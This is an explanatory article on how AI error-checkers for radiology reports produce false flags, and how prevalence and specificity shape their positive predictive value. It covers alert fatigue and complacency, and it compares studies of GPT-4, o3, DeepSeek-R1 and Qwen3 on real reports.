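# False alarms, alert fatigue and complacency when AI proofreads radiology reports

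## How reports are checked before signing, and why false flags are common

A radiology report describes what an X-ray, ultrasound, CT or MRI examination showed. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting such images, usually dictates the report into speech recognition software, corrects the text and signs it. The doctor who ordered the examination then decides on treatment partly from the report. Dictated reports contain slips, such as "left" where the radiologist meant "right", or a missing "no".

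Hospitals and software companies now use *checkers* to catch such slips. A checker is software that reads a report and marks possible errors, using either rules or a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). Each warning is a *flag*, and a flag on text with no real error is a *false flag*. Studies of checkers mostly count the errors they find rather than examine how radiologists respond. Radiologists who see many useless flags may gradually pay less attention to all of them, which is *alert fatigue*. If most flags are good, radiologists may instead read their own reports less carefully because the software is also checking them, which is *complacency*.

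### From dictation to sign-off

*Self-editing* is the radiologist's own proofreading of the draft that speech recognition produces. It ends at *sign-off*, when the radiologist finalises the report and it becomes the official record. Professional bodies expect self-editing but say little about it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, states this expectation in one short sentence. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) also lists what to look for: typing errors, deleted words, and confusing or conflicting statements. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) lists missed negatives, substituted words and the wrong side of the body as common and potentially serious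 errors that proofreading can prevent.

A trainee's report gets a second reader. At University Hospital Basel, the trainee dictates a draft, goes over the case with a senior colleague and sends a corrected preliminary report to a staff radiologist, who edits and signs it. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining of the report*, compared 78,625 of these preliminary reports with the signed versions. The words that staff radiologists added or deleted most often were "one", "none", "right" and "left". (The reports were in German, where "one" and "none" are *eine* and *keine*, which speech recognition can confuse just as easily.) When a senior radiologist dictates a report and signs it straight away, their own editing is the only check.

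Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 general clinical notes from dictation to signature. The error rate was 7.4% in the raw speech recognition text, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist had corrected it and 0.3% after the physician had signed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the transcriptionist's corrections. A radiologist who self-edits has to make those corrections and also sign the report.

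A checker can flag possible errors at several points along this path. Microsoft's *Navigate in-line alerts*, a help page for its radiology reporting program PowerScribe One, describes two of them. During dictation, the program underlines the suspect words and puts a yellow caution sign beside the line, and both disappear once the radiologist corrects the text. If a discrepancy remains at signing, a pop-up appears, and the radiologist can review the problem or click OK and continue. Clicking OK is an *override*, which means dismissing a flag or signing without acting on it, whether or not the flag was right.

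*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a checker on finished drafts in the background, so that it raises flags some time before sign-off. A checker could also run just after sign-off. The Royal College of Radiologists encourages departments to hold a signed report back for up to two minutes so that its author can fix typing errors, and although the College did not propose this delay for checkers, one could use it. Once somebody else has opened the report, a correction requires a documented amendment and a notice to everyone affected, so a late flag takes more work to act on than an early one.

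### One report, two flags

Here is an invented CT report, cut down to a few lines.

> *Findings:* The liver is normal in size and shape. Several small cysts in the liver. A 9 mm stone in the left ureter, with swelling of the left kidney above it.
>
> *Impression:* Obstructing 9 mm stone in the right ureter.

Suppose a checker raises two flags on a report. The first is for a stone described as on the left in the findings but on the right in the impression. This is a real error, and it's important because a surgeon may read only the impression. The second is for calling the liver "normal" while also describing cysts in it. This flag is false because a liver can have a normal overall shape and still contain cysts, and any radiologist would read the two sentences that way. Kim and colleagues found a false flag of this kind on a real report, where the software flagged "normal morphology" as contradicting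 a description of numerous liver lesions.

Both flags take the radiologist time. A glance at the text is enough to resolve the liver flag, but the radiologist has to go back to the images for the stone because the text doesn't show which side is correct. If the radiologist had dictated "right" in both places, there would have been no contradiction for a text-only checker to find.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

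The *positive predictive value* (PPV, also called precision) is the share of flags that point to a real error. Three other quantities determine it. *Prevalence* is the share of reports that contain an error before the checker runs. *Sensitivity* is the share of erroneous reports that the checker flags, and *specificity* is the share of error-free reports that it leaves alone.

Take *N* reports with prevalence *p*. Of these, *N* × *p* contain an error, and the checker flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. The remaining *N* × (1 − *p*) are clean, and it wrongly flags a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing true flags by all flags makes *N* cancel:

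$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical checker that catches every error and has 90% specificity, in a setting where 1% of reports contain an error. Among 10,000 reports, the checker correctly flags the 100 that contain errors. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 correct reports, which adds 990 false flags. That makes about ten false flags for each true one, a PPV of 9%. Some early systems did worse than this. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, had a PPV of 6% on real reports.

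The table shows how the PPV changes with prevalence and specificity, again for a checker that misses nothing.

| Prevalence | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

For half the flags to be right, the share of clean reports wrongly flagged must be about as low as the share of reports with errors. If one report in a hundred contains an error, that requires a specificity of about 99%. Sensitivity affects the PPV much less. In the worked case, halving sensitivity lowers the PPV from 9% to 5%, whereas raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases it to 50%.

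Which row of the table describes a real department depends on whether errors are counted in drafts or in signed reports. In Basel, staff radiologists changed the word "left" about once per 14 preliminary reports, and "right" about as often. Earlier studies of finished reports, which Vosshenrich and colleagues cite for comparison, found side errors in about one report in 2,000, the rate in the table's top row. The difference between these rates overstates how many side errors proofreading removes, because some of the Basel changes added or deleted whole findings rather than correcting a slip. Still, a side-error checker has a far easier task on trainees' drafts than on signed reports.

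PPV also depends on what counts as an error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, found at least one error in 4.6% of 95,582 ordinary reports from a Chinese hospital, counting typing mistakes and misnumbered lines as errors. Kim and colleagues scored a flag on a typing mistake as false, so the same flag could raise PPV in one study and lower it in the other.

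The model that Wang and colleagues tested reached a PPV of 90%, with sensitivity and specificity both reported as 0.99. At their prevalence, the formula gives a PPV of 83% if specificity is exactly 99%, and 90% if it is just under 99.5%. Two checkers with the same published specificity, rounded to two decimals, can therefore differ noticeably in how many false flags a radiologist sees.

### Why the usual test sets hide the problem

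Real errors are rare and take a lot of work to find, so researchers often take clean reports, insert errors into some of them and count how many the checker catches. If half the test reports contain an error, the same checker from the worked case scores a PPV of 91%, because the test set contains too few clean reports to generate many false flags. The measured sensitivity and specificity can still be accurate, but at 1% prevalence, a specificity of 90% means that about ten clean reports are falsely flagged for every report that contains an error.

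Even the specificity may be unreliable. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) tested four language models on 100 reports with inserted errors and only 20 without. They counted one false flag across the 80 readings of error-free reports, when a model marked "S1" as an error for "L1" in a correct description of a spinal fusion. But a checker with 90% specificity would have about a one-in-eight chance of raising no false flags on 20 clean reports, so 20 reports are too few to distinguish a checker that would be tolerable in daily use from one that would be a nuisance. The count also left out several changes that the models had labelled as suggestions, such as giving a kidney stone's size in centimetres instead of millimetres, though a radiologist would still have had to read them.

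Inserted errors also may not resemble the ones radiologists make, as Kim and colleagues point out. Studies that use them tend to become known for their detection rates. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors inserted into 200 reports, against 89.3% for senior radiologists, and did it faster and more cheaply. These results are useful for judging how well GPT-4 finds errors, but a department can't use them to predict how many false flags it will get in routine work.

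### Acting on a flag and trusting silence

A radiologist may act on a checker's flag, or may take the absence of flags as a sign that the report is fine. Research on alarms calls the first response *compliance* and the second *reliance*, following Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), explains that the distinction is useful because researchers can observe and measure both responses without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

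False flags can make radiologists less willing to act on correct ones. At a PPV of 9%, ten of every eleven flags should be dismissed, and a radiologist used to dismissing them may dismiss the correct one too. A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, however, because a radiologist with perfect judgement would override 91% of the flags in the worked case. Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many of the overridden flags were correct.

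Radiologists come to trust unflagged reports when the checker has a good record. If 1% of reports contain an error, and the checker has 90% specificity and catches 80% of errors, only about one unflagged report in 450 contains an error. Wang and colleagues put the workload of senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals at over 100 reports a day. At that pace, a radiologist who stopped self-editing and relied on the checker would let an error through about once a working week. They might never find out, because wrongly trusting an unflagged report produces almost no feedback, whereas false flags are easy to notice.

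*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms affect only compliance and missed problems only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no help, and others had an automatic alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The alarm that missed failures reduced only reliance, but the one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students who had the alarm prone to false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect alarm even when their alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also less accurate at detecting failures than students with no alarm.

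A checker with many false flags might keep radiologists reading their own reports, though this is an inference from students monitoring a gauge. In the false-alarm condition, 40 of the 72 alarms were correct, a PPV of 56%, which is high by the standards of report checking. Drnec and colleagues report that PPV strongly affects reliance only below about 75%, so making a poor checker much more precise could lead people to trust it more when it flags nothing.

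*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, but it also describes an experiment in which people with an unreliable aid still caught fewer of its failures than people working by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are juggling several tasks at the end of a shift, as radiologists often are.

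*Automation bias*, which is closely related to complacency, means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. The standard definition, from Mosier and colleagues, calls these commission errors and omission errors (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). Complacency is the drop in effort rather than the mistake itself, so a complacent radiologist makes no omission error if the drafts happen to contain no errors. The mistakes happen in other kinds of clinical work. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when an alert system did not flag them than when they had no alert system.

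### What a department would need to know

The share of a checker's flags that are false is the easiest thing to measure, because it takes only a set of ordinary reports and some experts to judge the flags. Learning what radiologists do with true and false flags is harder, because someone has to record their decisions as they work. Finding out whether radiologists edit their own drafts less when they have a checker is harder still, because it requires comparing drafts from just before the checking step, with and without a checker in use, and few departments keep those drafts in a form researchers could study.

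Flag counts alone don't show whether signed reports contain fewer errors, which is what matters to patients. Suppose self-editing leaves errors in 1% of reports, the checker catches 80% of them and radiologists fix every one it catches. Then 0.2% of signed reports contain errors. If self-editing slips and 5% of reports contain an error when the checker runs, 1% of signed reports will still contain one, the same share as if the department had never installed the checker. At 90% specificity, the checker's PPV would rise from 7% to 30%, so it would seem to be improving to anyone who watched only the flags.

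## GPT-4 and o3 on ordinary reports: most flags were false

In two studies, researchers based mostly at Yonsei University in Seoul counted the false flags that a language model raised on ordinary hospital reports, with no errors added. The first study tested GPT-4 on head CT reports. The second tested o3, a later OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers, and tried to reduce the number of false flags. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the studies are a poor guide to how many errors a current model can find, but they still show where the false flags came from and what it took to remove some of them.

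### GPT-4 on head CT reports

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, took 10,300 head CT reports from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They copied 300 of the reports and inserted errors into the copies, then used 200 of the resulting 600 reports to adjust their prompt and the other 400 to test GPT-4. It caught 89% of factual errors, such as a wrong side or measurement, and 84% of interpretive errors, such as a finding missing from the impression. According to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*, a trade news article, the eight human readers in the study caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors and took 82 to 121 seconds per report, compared with 16 seconds for GPT-4.

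The researchers then gave GPT-4 the remaining 10,000 reports, which physicians had judged free of errors. It found 96 real errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct (its PPV). The group's second study gives this figure as 6%, or roughly 15 false flags for each true one. These percentages imply between 1,500 and 1,800 false flags. If each was on a different report, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15% to 18% of the clean reports, a specificity of 82% to 85%.

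The researchers judged 14% of the false flags potentially beneficial. That is more than 200 flags, over twice the number of real errors. If these are counted along with the real errors, just under one flag in five was worth reading.

GPT-4 raised more false flags, and missed more errors, on reports with several impressions. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers' explanation was that an impression ranks findings by importance as well as summarising them, and GPT-4 was good at checking facts but poor at judging importance. If a radiologist deliberately leaves a harmless old cyst out of the impression, a checker that can't judge importance may flag it as an omission.

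Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the PPV to 12%. However, Kim and colleagues point out in the second study that this analysis re-ran only the flags already known to be false. The added examples could therefore remove only false flags, whereas in daily use they could also remove true ones.

### Splitting the job into steps

The head CT study also compared two prompts for GPT-4. One gave higher sensitivity and the other higher specificity, and neither was better overall. For the second study, published in June 2026, the group therefore tried using one prompt to look for possible errors and another to decide which were real.

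Kim and colleagues drew 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, 250 each from X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI, and ran all of them through three designs. The simplest was a single prompt that told o3 to find errors and discard doubtful ones in one go. The second design put an extractor in front of that prompt. The third also split o3's work in two. An earlier version of the paper, Kim, Lee and colleagues' *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report Error Detection* (2025), prints the instructions for the full three-step design:

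1. **Extractor.** GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, copies out the findings and the impression. It discards the clinical history, technique, headers and signatures, moves any addendum into the section it amends, and replaces dates with a placeholder.
2. **Detector.** o3 reads the extracted text and looks for errors that a reader could spot without the images, such as conflicting sides or measurements. If it finds one, it quotes the passage and gives a reason.
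3. **Verifier.** In a fresh session, o3 receives the extracted text together with the suspected error and decides whether the error is real.

Two physicians checked each flag against the original report, and two radiologists settled the final labels. The last row of the table shows the three-step design with o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in place of o3. The false flags in that row are calculated from the published PPVs.

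| Design | True flags | False flags | PPV | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | 3.3–10.7% |
| Extractor, then single prompt | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | 4.3–13.2% |
| Extractor, detector, verifier | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | 9.0–25.2% |
| The same three steps with o4-mini | 12 | 136 | 8.1% | 4.7–13.6% |

The three-step design more than halved the false flags and still found every error that the simpler designs found. Several of the 14 errors could have affected treatment. In one MRI report, the findings placed a 7 mm lesion, either an abscess or a tumour, on the left side of the brain, but the impression placed it on the right. A head CT report that should have ruled out a new haemorrhage read "New acute intracranial hemorrhage" because the word "no" was missing.

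Most of the improvement disappeared with o4-mini. A hospital that used the three-step design with this cheaper model would have had about the same PPV as one that used the two-step design with o3.

Kim and colleagues also tried the designs on two public collections of chest X-ray reports, CheXpert and Open-i, using 300 reports from each. Every design found two real errors in each collection. On CheXpert, false flags fell from 25 with the single prompt to 19 with the extractor and 13 with all three steps. On Open-i, they rose from 22 to 41 with the extractor, perhaps because those reports had already been cleaned and it had little left to remove, then fell to 17 with all three steps. The final PPVs were 13.3% and 10.5%. The paper describes the improvement as robust across datasets, but two real errors per collection are too few to support that. None of the differences was statistically significant,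 and the interval for the final CheXpert PPV runs from 2% to 41%. One of the two Open-i errors is also debatable. The radiologist had described a heart "near top normal in size" in the findings and an enlarged heart in the impression. If that were only a difference in wording, the final Open-i PPV would drop to 5%.

### How a second look can reject a false flag

In one of the study's reports, the radiologist wrote that the images of the low pelvis were poor but showed no masses, and later described metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) in the pelvic bones. The extractor keeps both sentences because both are findings. A detector that compares them word by word matches "no masses" in the pelvis against tumours in the pelvis and reports a contradiction. The two simpler designs raised this false flag.

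The verifier's instructions are stricter, requiring the error to be a contradiction or inaccuracy within the report itself, and so obvious that every trained radiologist would agree it is wrong. The pelvis flag fails this test because the first sentence is about the soft tissues inside the pelvis and the second is about the bones around them. Both can be true, so the verifier should reject the flag.

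In the chest section of another report, the radiologist called the heart and great vessels normal. In the abdomen section, the radiologist described the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood up from the lower body, as markedly compressed. A radiologist would not have to correct either sentence, because the first covers only the chest. They conflict only if a reader takes both to cover the same part of the body, since the inferior vena cava is one of the great vessels.

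The extractor prevents some false flags before the verifier runs. One report's header listed an earlier scan from 20 October for comparison, while the text referred to another from 5 October. Both dates were correct, but with the single prompt, the model flagged them as a contradiction. When the extractor removed the header, the apparent contradiction disappeared.

The stricter test also narrows what o3 looks for, because its instructions exclude disagreements over what belongs in the impression from what counts as an error. This should remove many of the false flags that GPT-4 raised on reports with several impressions, but o3 may also fail to flag a finding that the radiologist forgot to carry into the impression.

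It is less clear whether the verifier contributed to the improvement in practice. The cost tables in the earlier version of Kim and colleagues' paper list 88 verifier runs on the MIMIC-III reports, and the final number of flags was also 88. The counts also match for CheXpert (15 runs and 15 flags) and Open-i (19 of each). If these counts include every run, the verifier confirmed every suspected error it received, and the improvement came from the new detector prompt. But the tables may have logged only the runs that ended in a flag. The PPV of 15.9% stands either way, but the difference matters to a hospital considering adding a verifier to its own checker. The study did not test the new detector without the verifier, which would have settled the question.

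### The false flags that remain

Kim and colleagues took 30 false flags at random from each design, and two radiologists sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the false flag | Single prompt | With extractor | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header or history compared with the main text | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Different body regions or sections treated as one | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Abbreviation, spelling or formatting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
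| Acceptable wording "corrected" to another wording | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Contradiction claimed without enough support | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Text altered by the extractor | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With all three steps, 53% of the false flags were rewordings and 43% were unsupported contradictions. In an invented example of a rewording, the checker flags "enlarged heart" in the findings because the impression has "cardiomegaly", which means the same thing. In an unsupported contradiction, the checker compares the wrong statements or treats two compatible statements as a conflict.

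The three steps evidently removed many of the difficult false flags too, although these percentages make it look as if they removed only the simple ones. The estimated number of rewordings, scaled up from the samples, fell from about 70 in the second design to 39 in the third, and unsupported contradictions fell from about 65 to 32. Together, these decreases account for most of the 77 false flags that disappeared at that stage. The estimates are rough because they come from samples of 30.

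Kim and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's limited understanding of clinical context. The design may also contribute, because the verifier is the same model as the detector and reads the same text. If o3 misinterprets a phrase the first time, it may well do so again. The verifier has no images, and the extractor has already removed the patient's history, which a radiologist might use to decide whether two descriptions are consistent. The study did not test whether verification would improve with a different model or the full report.

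### Minutes per real error

For a radiologist who signs 100 reports a day, the single prompt would raise about 19 flags and the three-step design about 9. Either way, just over one flag would point to a real error. Kim and colleagues did not time anyone reviewing flags, but they estimated costs for reviews of 30, 60 and 120 seconds. At 60 seconds per flag, the radiologist would spend about 16 minutes reviewing flags for each real error with the single prompt, and about 6 minutes with the three-step design.

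How often reports were flagged depended heavily on the type of scan. CT reports were the longest in the sample, and the single prompt flagged 36% of them, compared with 8% of X-ray reports. The three-step design cut these rates to 14% and 4%. A radiologist who reads only CT would still see about 14 flags per 100 reports, 12 of them false.

The saving could also be smaller than it looks, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the flags that survive three steps are harder to judge. Dismissing a flag about a date in a header takes a moment, but deciding whether two descriptions of a lesion are compatible may mean going back to the images. If each surviving flag took two minutes to check and each of the single prompt's flags took one, the three-step design would need nearly 13 minutes per real error, not much less than the single prompt's 16.

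Radiologists' time is almost the whole cost. At the American salaries used in the study, a minute of review costs $4.74. Checking the 88 flags from the three-step design would cost about $417 per 1,000 reports, and running the models less than $6. Checking even two more false flags per 1,000 reports would cost more than a cheaper model could save, and o4-mini raised about 60 more.

A PPV of 16% could still be useful. The human readers in the head CT study took 82 to 121 seconds to proofread a report, so a second person would need about 2.3 to 3.4 hours to reread 100 reports. Checking nine flags takes about nine minutes. That could be worthwhile for a department that wants a second check on finished reports and can assign it to someone who isn't dictating. A radiologist who has to stop work for each flag may disagree.

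Kim and colleagues suggest that their background checker raise flags almost immediately for emergency and intensive care patients, before discharge for other inpatients, and in batches before the next appointment for outpatients. They would start with urgent or high-risk patients and use radiologists' decisions to adapt the checker to each hospital. They also want the reason for each flag to appear beside it, inside the image-viewing software radiologists already use.

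Nobody has tested this schedule. Batching would reduce interruptions but leave the same number of flags to review. It is also hard to reconcile with the plan to raise flags before sign-off. An outpatient's next appointment may be weeks away, and by then the referring doctor will usually have read the report and perhaps acted on it. Missed errors are more harmful in high-risk patients, but starting with those patients improves the PPV only if their reports contain more errors, which the study did not examine.

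### Why the PPV could be higher in use

Kim and colleagues call their PPV a likely lower bound because they counted typing errors as false flags, along with any suspected error they could not confirm from the images. Counting typing errors this way probably made little difference to the three-step design, as none of its 30 sampled false flags involved spelling or formatting. The unconfirmed errors could have mattered more. If all the unsupported contradictions had been real errors, which is very unlikely, the PPV would have been about 52%.

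The choice of reports also kept the PPV down. MIMIC-III has a column for notes that a physician has identified as erroneous, and the researchers used it to select only reports they considered error-free. The 14 errors were ones this filter missed. The reports were also finished, while the proposed checker would run on drafts, which contain more errors.

The three-step design wrongly flagged about 7.5% of clean reports (a specificity of 92.5%), and the single prompt wrongly flagged 18%. If 5% of drafts contained an error and each design caught 80% of those errors, the PPV on drafts would be about 36% for the three-step design and about 19% for the single prompt. Both the 5% and the 80% are assumptions. Sensitivity can't be calculated from the study because the reviewers looked only at flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors all three designs missed.

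The study also has no data on how radiologists respond to flags. Its reviewers' only task was to accept or reject each flag, with one click, on other people's old reports. They had no reports of their own waiting for sign-off. Kim and colleagues warn that frequent false flags lead to alert fatigue and mention automation bias as a risk, but they measured neither.

### Newer models and other hospitals

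The best later comparison with an ordinary workload comes from a Chinese emergency department, where Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 reports that senior doctors had not yet reviewed (*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*). It flagged 207 of them, and 117 of the flags were correct, a PPV of 56.5%. Of the 90 false flags, 17 were potentially useful, for example because they suggested a clearer impression.

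That is more than three times the PPV of o3 with three steps, but DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged about 13% of clean reports, against 7.5% for the three-step design. Its PPV was higher because errors were more common in the emergency drafts, at least 14.6% of which contained one. At the 1.4% rate that o3 found in MIMIC-III, DeepSeek-R1's PPV would have been about 10% even if it had missed nothing. The two studies also counted different errors. Omissions were the most common error in the emergency reports, with 56 of the 117, but Kim and colleagues told their verifier to disregard many disputes about omissions.

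PPV isn't always poor when errors are rare, however. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to find errors and combined its output with GPT-4's in a vote on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. According to a news summary, *Fine Tuned LLMs Improve Radiology Report Accuracy*, the two models flagged 606 reports, about 1%. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of those. Both confirmed an error in 99, and at least one did in 163.

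The PPV was therefore either 50% or 82%, depending on whether both radiologists or only one had to confirm an error. They disagreed on 64 of the 200 flags, so whether a flag counts as false is partly a matter of judgement. By either count, the two models together wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean reports, a far smaller share than GPT-4 alone did on head CT. However, the vote probably missed more errors. It found between 5 and 9 confirmed errors per 1,000 reports, while o3 found 14 per 1,000 in MIMIC-III, though the reports came from different hospitals and the reviewers used different rules.

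Other recent tests can't establish how often flags would be false on ordinary reports, because of the reports they used. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected real errors made by radiologists and found false-positive rates of 3% to 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but each rate rests on just 100 clean reports. If 1.4% of reports had errors, DeepSeek-R1's results would give a PPV of roughly 20% to 30%. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, inserted an error into each of their 1,024 test reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors, but the test couldn't measure how often it flags clean reports because it included none.

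Wang and colleagues compared five newer models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 10,000 randomly chosen reports. They selected Qwen3, which later reached the 90% PPV at the hospital in Kunming.

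## Qwen3 in Kunming: nine in ten flags were right

Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, on 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports from three months of routine work at a hospital in Kunming, in south-west China. Nine in ten of its flags pointed to a real error, compared with 6% for GPT-4 and 16% for o3 with three steps. The difference comes partly from a much lower rate of false flags and partly from how the researchers defined an error.

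### Five false flags per thousand reports

Two radiologists, with 18 and 21 years of experience, each read every report for errors. They did not see the images, the patients' records or the model's output, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They confirmed an error in 4,431 reports (4.6%) and found none in the other 91,151. Wang and colleagues count omissions and contradictions between the findings and the impression as *interpretive* errors. They count wrong sides, wrong or mistyped words, and slips such as a misnumbered line or "cm" for "mm" as *factual* errors.

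The researchers picked Qwen3 from five models because it had the highest accuracy, 96%, in a trial on 10,000 reports. Accuracy is a weak measure when errors are rare. A checker that never flagged anything would have scored about 95%, so the measure favours models that flag sparingly. The 96% is also hard to reconcile with the full run. It implies that Qwen3 made about 400 mistakes in the trial, yet it made only 644 across the whole collection, which was more than nine times as large. The prompt or the scoring may have changed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

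In the full run, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the erroneous reports, or about 4,390. If those were 90% of its flags, the other 10% were about 490 false flags, on roughly 0.5% of the clean reports. This estimate fits the total of 644 mistakes, which also includes errors that Qwen3 found but put in the wrong category. Subtracting the 490 false flags and about 45 missed errors would leave around 110 miscategorized errors.

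A senior radiologist who reviews 100 reports a day would see about five flags, with a false one every other day. The three-step o3 design would raise about nine, seven of them false.

Qwen3's flags were more often wrong when the check required judgement. Of the contradictions it flagged, 75% were real, as were 83% of the omissions and 100% of the misnumbered lines, wrong units and similar slips. These percentages count a real error in the wrong category as a mistake, so they slightly understate how often there was something to fix. Spine reports made up 7% of the collection but accounted for 23% of the mistakes. Wang and colleagues put this down to long descriptions of wear and tear, in which radiologists use many near-synonyms, such as "osteophyte" and "spur".

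They suggest that the software raise automatic alerts for high-confidence factual errors and offer possible interpretive errors only as prompts for review. This would keep the least reliable flags from interrupting radiologists, but it would also give less prominence to omissions and contradictions, some of which could change a patient's treatment.

### A second hospital and a test against radiologists

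Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 44,839 reports from a hospital in Yuxi, in the same province. Qwen3's accuracy there rounds to 100%, so it made fewer than about 225 mistakes of any kind. The experts' agreement figures imply that both marked an error in at least 1,460 reports. Even if all Qwen3's mistakes had been false flags, its PPV would have been about 87%.

Qwen3's balanced accuracy, which gives rare errors as much weight as clean reports, fell from 0.98 in Kunming to 0.94 at the second hospital, so it probably missed or miscategorised a larger share of the errors there. The two hospitals belong to the same university, and the same two experts labelled both sets of reports. The test therefore shows that Qwen3 could handle another hospital's reports, but not whether other experts would have agreed with its flags.

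The researchers also compared Qwen3 with three radiologists on 300 of the Kunming reports. The radiologists had 10, 6 and 3 years of experience, and had to find each error and name its category. Qwen3 correctly identified 96% of the 335 errors, and the radiologists 67%, 53% and 45%. Qwen3 took about 6 seconds per report, and the radiologists took 56 to 68 seconds.

This comparison can't show who raises fewer false flags, because all 300 reports contained an error. The tests of GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues have the same limitation. The comparison also underrates the radiologists, since finding an error but choosing the wrong category counted as a failure. They also worked without the images, which a radiologist would normally use to decide which of two conflicting statements is correct.

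### Why the PPV was so high

Errors were more common in the Kunming reports than in the American reports Kim and colleagues used to test o3, and higher prevalence raises any checker's PPV. The table separates this effect from the checkers' quality by giving each one's PPV at the same three prevalences: 1%, Kunming's 4.6%, and the 14.6% that Shen and colleagues found in emergency drafts.

In *RadCoT*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt that takes a language model through six checks of a radiology report, such as anatomy, measurements and whether the impression matches the findings. They estimated its sensitivity in daily use at 75% and its specificity at 91%. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a very small language model trained on reports of PET/CT, a scan used mainly for cancer. In a test with errors inserted into some reports, the model wrongly flagged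 5.8% of the clean ones and did better than much larger general models.

| Checker | Clean reports wrongly flagged | PPV at 1% | PPV at 4.6% | PPV at 14.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Kunming | 0.5% | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| Small PET/CT model | 5.8% | 14% | 44% | 74% |
| o3 in three steps | 7.5% | 12% | 39% | 69% |
| RadCoT prompt | 9% | 8% | 29% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, emergency reports | 13% | 7% | 27% | 57% |

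The o3 and DeepSeek-R1 rows are calculated as if those models missed no errors, which makes them look better than they are. Even with that advantage, o3's PPV would be only 39% at Kunming's prevalence. Prevalence therefore explains less than half of the gap between 16% and 90%, and the rest comes from Qwen3's far lower rate of false flags. At 1% prevalence, about two-thirds of Qwen3's flags would still be right. If only one report in 2,000 contained an error, as in the older studies of side errors in finished reports, its PPV would drop to 8%.

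Qwen3's small number of false flags is harder to explain. Being a newer model doesn't fully explain it, because the version that Wang and colleagues used dates from July 2025, only three months after o3, and it beat the more recent GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro in their trial. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3, on 200 emergency reports, half of them with inserted errors. It raised false flags on 22.5% of the reports, and only 48% of its flags were right.

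Some of that difference may be due to chance or to details of the set-up. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 raised false flags on 16.5% of the 200 reports but on only 4% of another test set of 100, although the instructions and the kinds of inserted error were the same. On 800 real reports, the rate was 11%. Figures from one or two hundred reports are evidently a poor guide to how many false flags a department will see.

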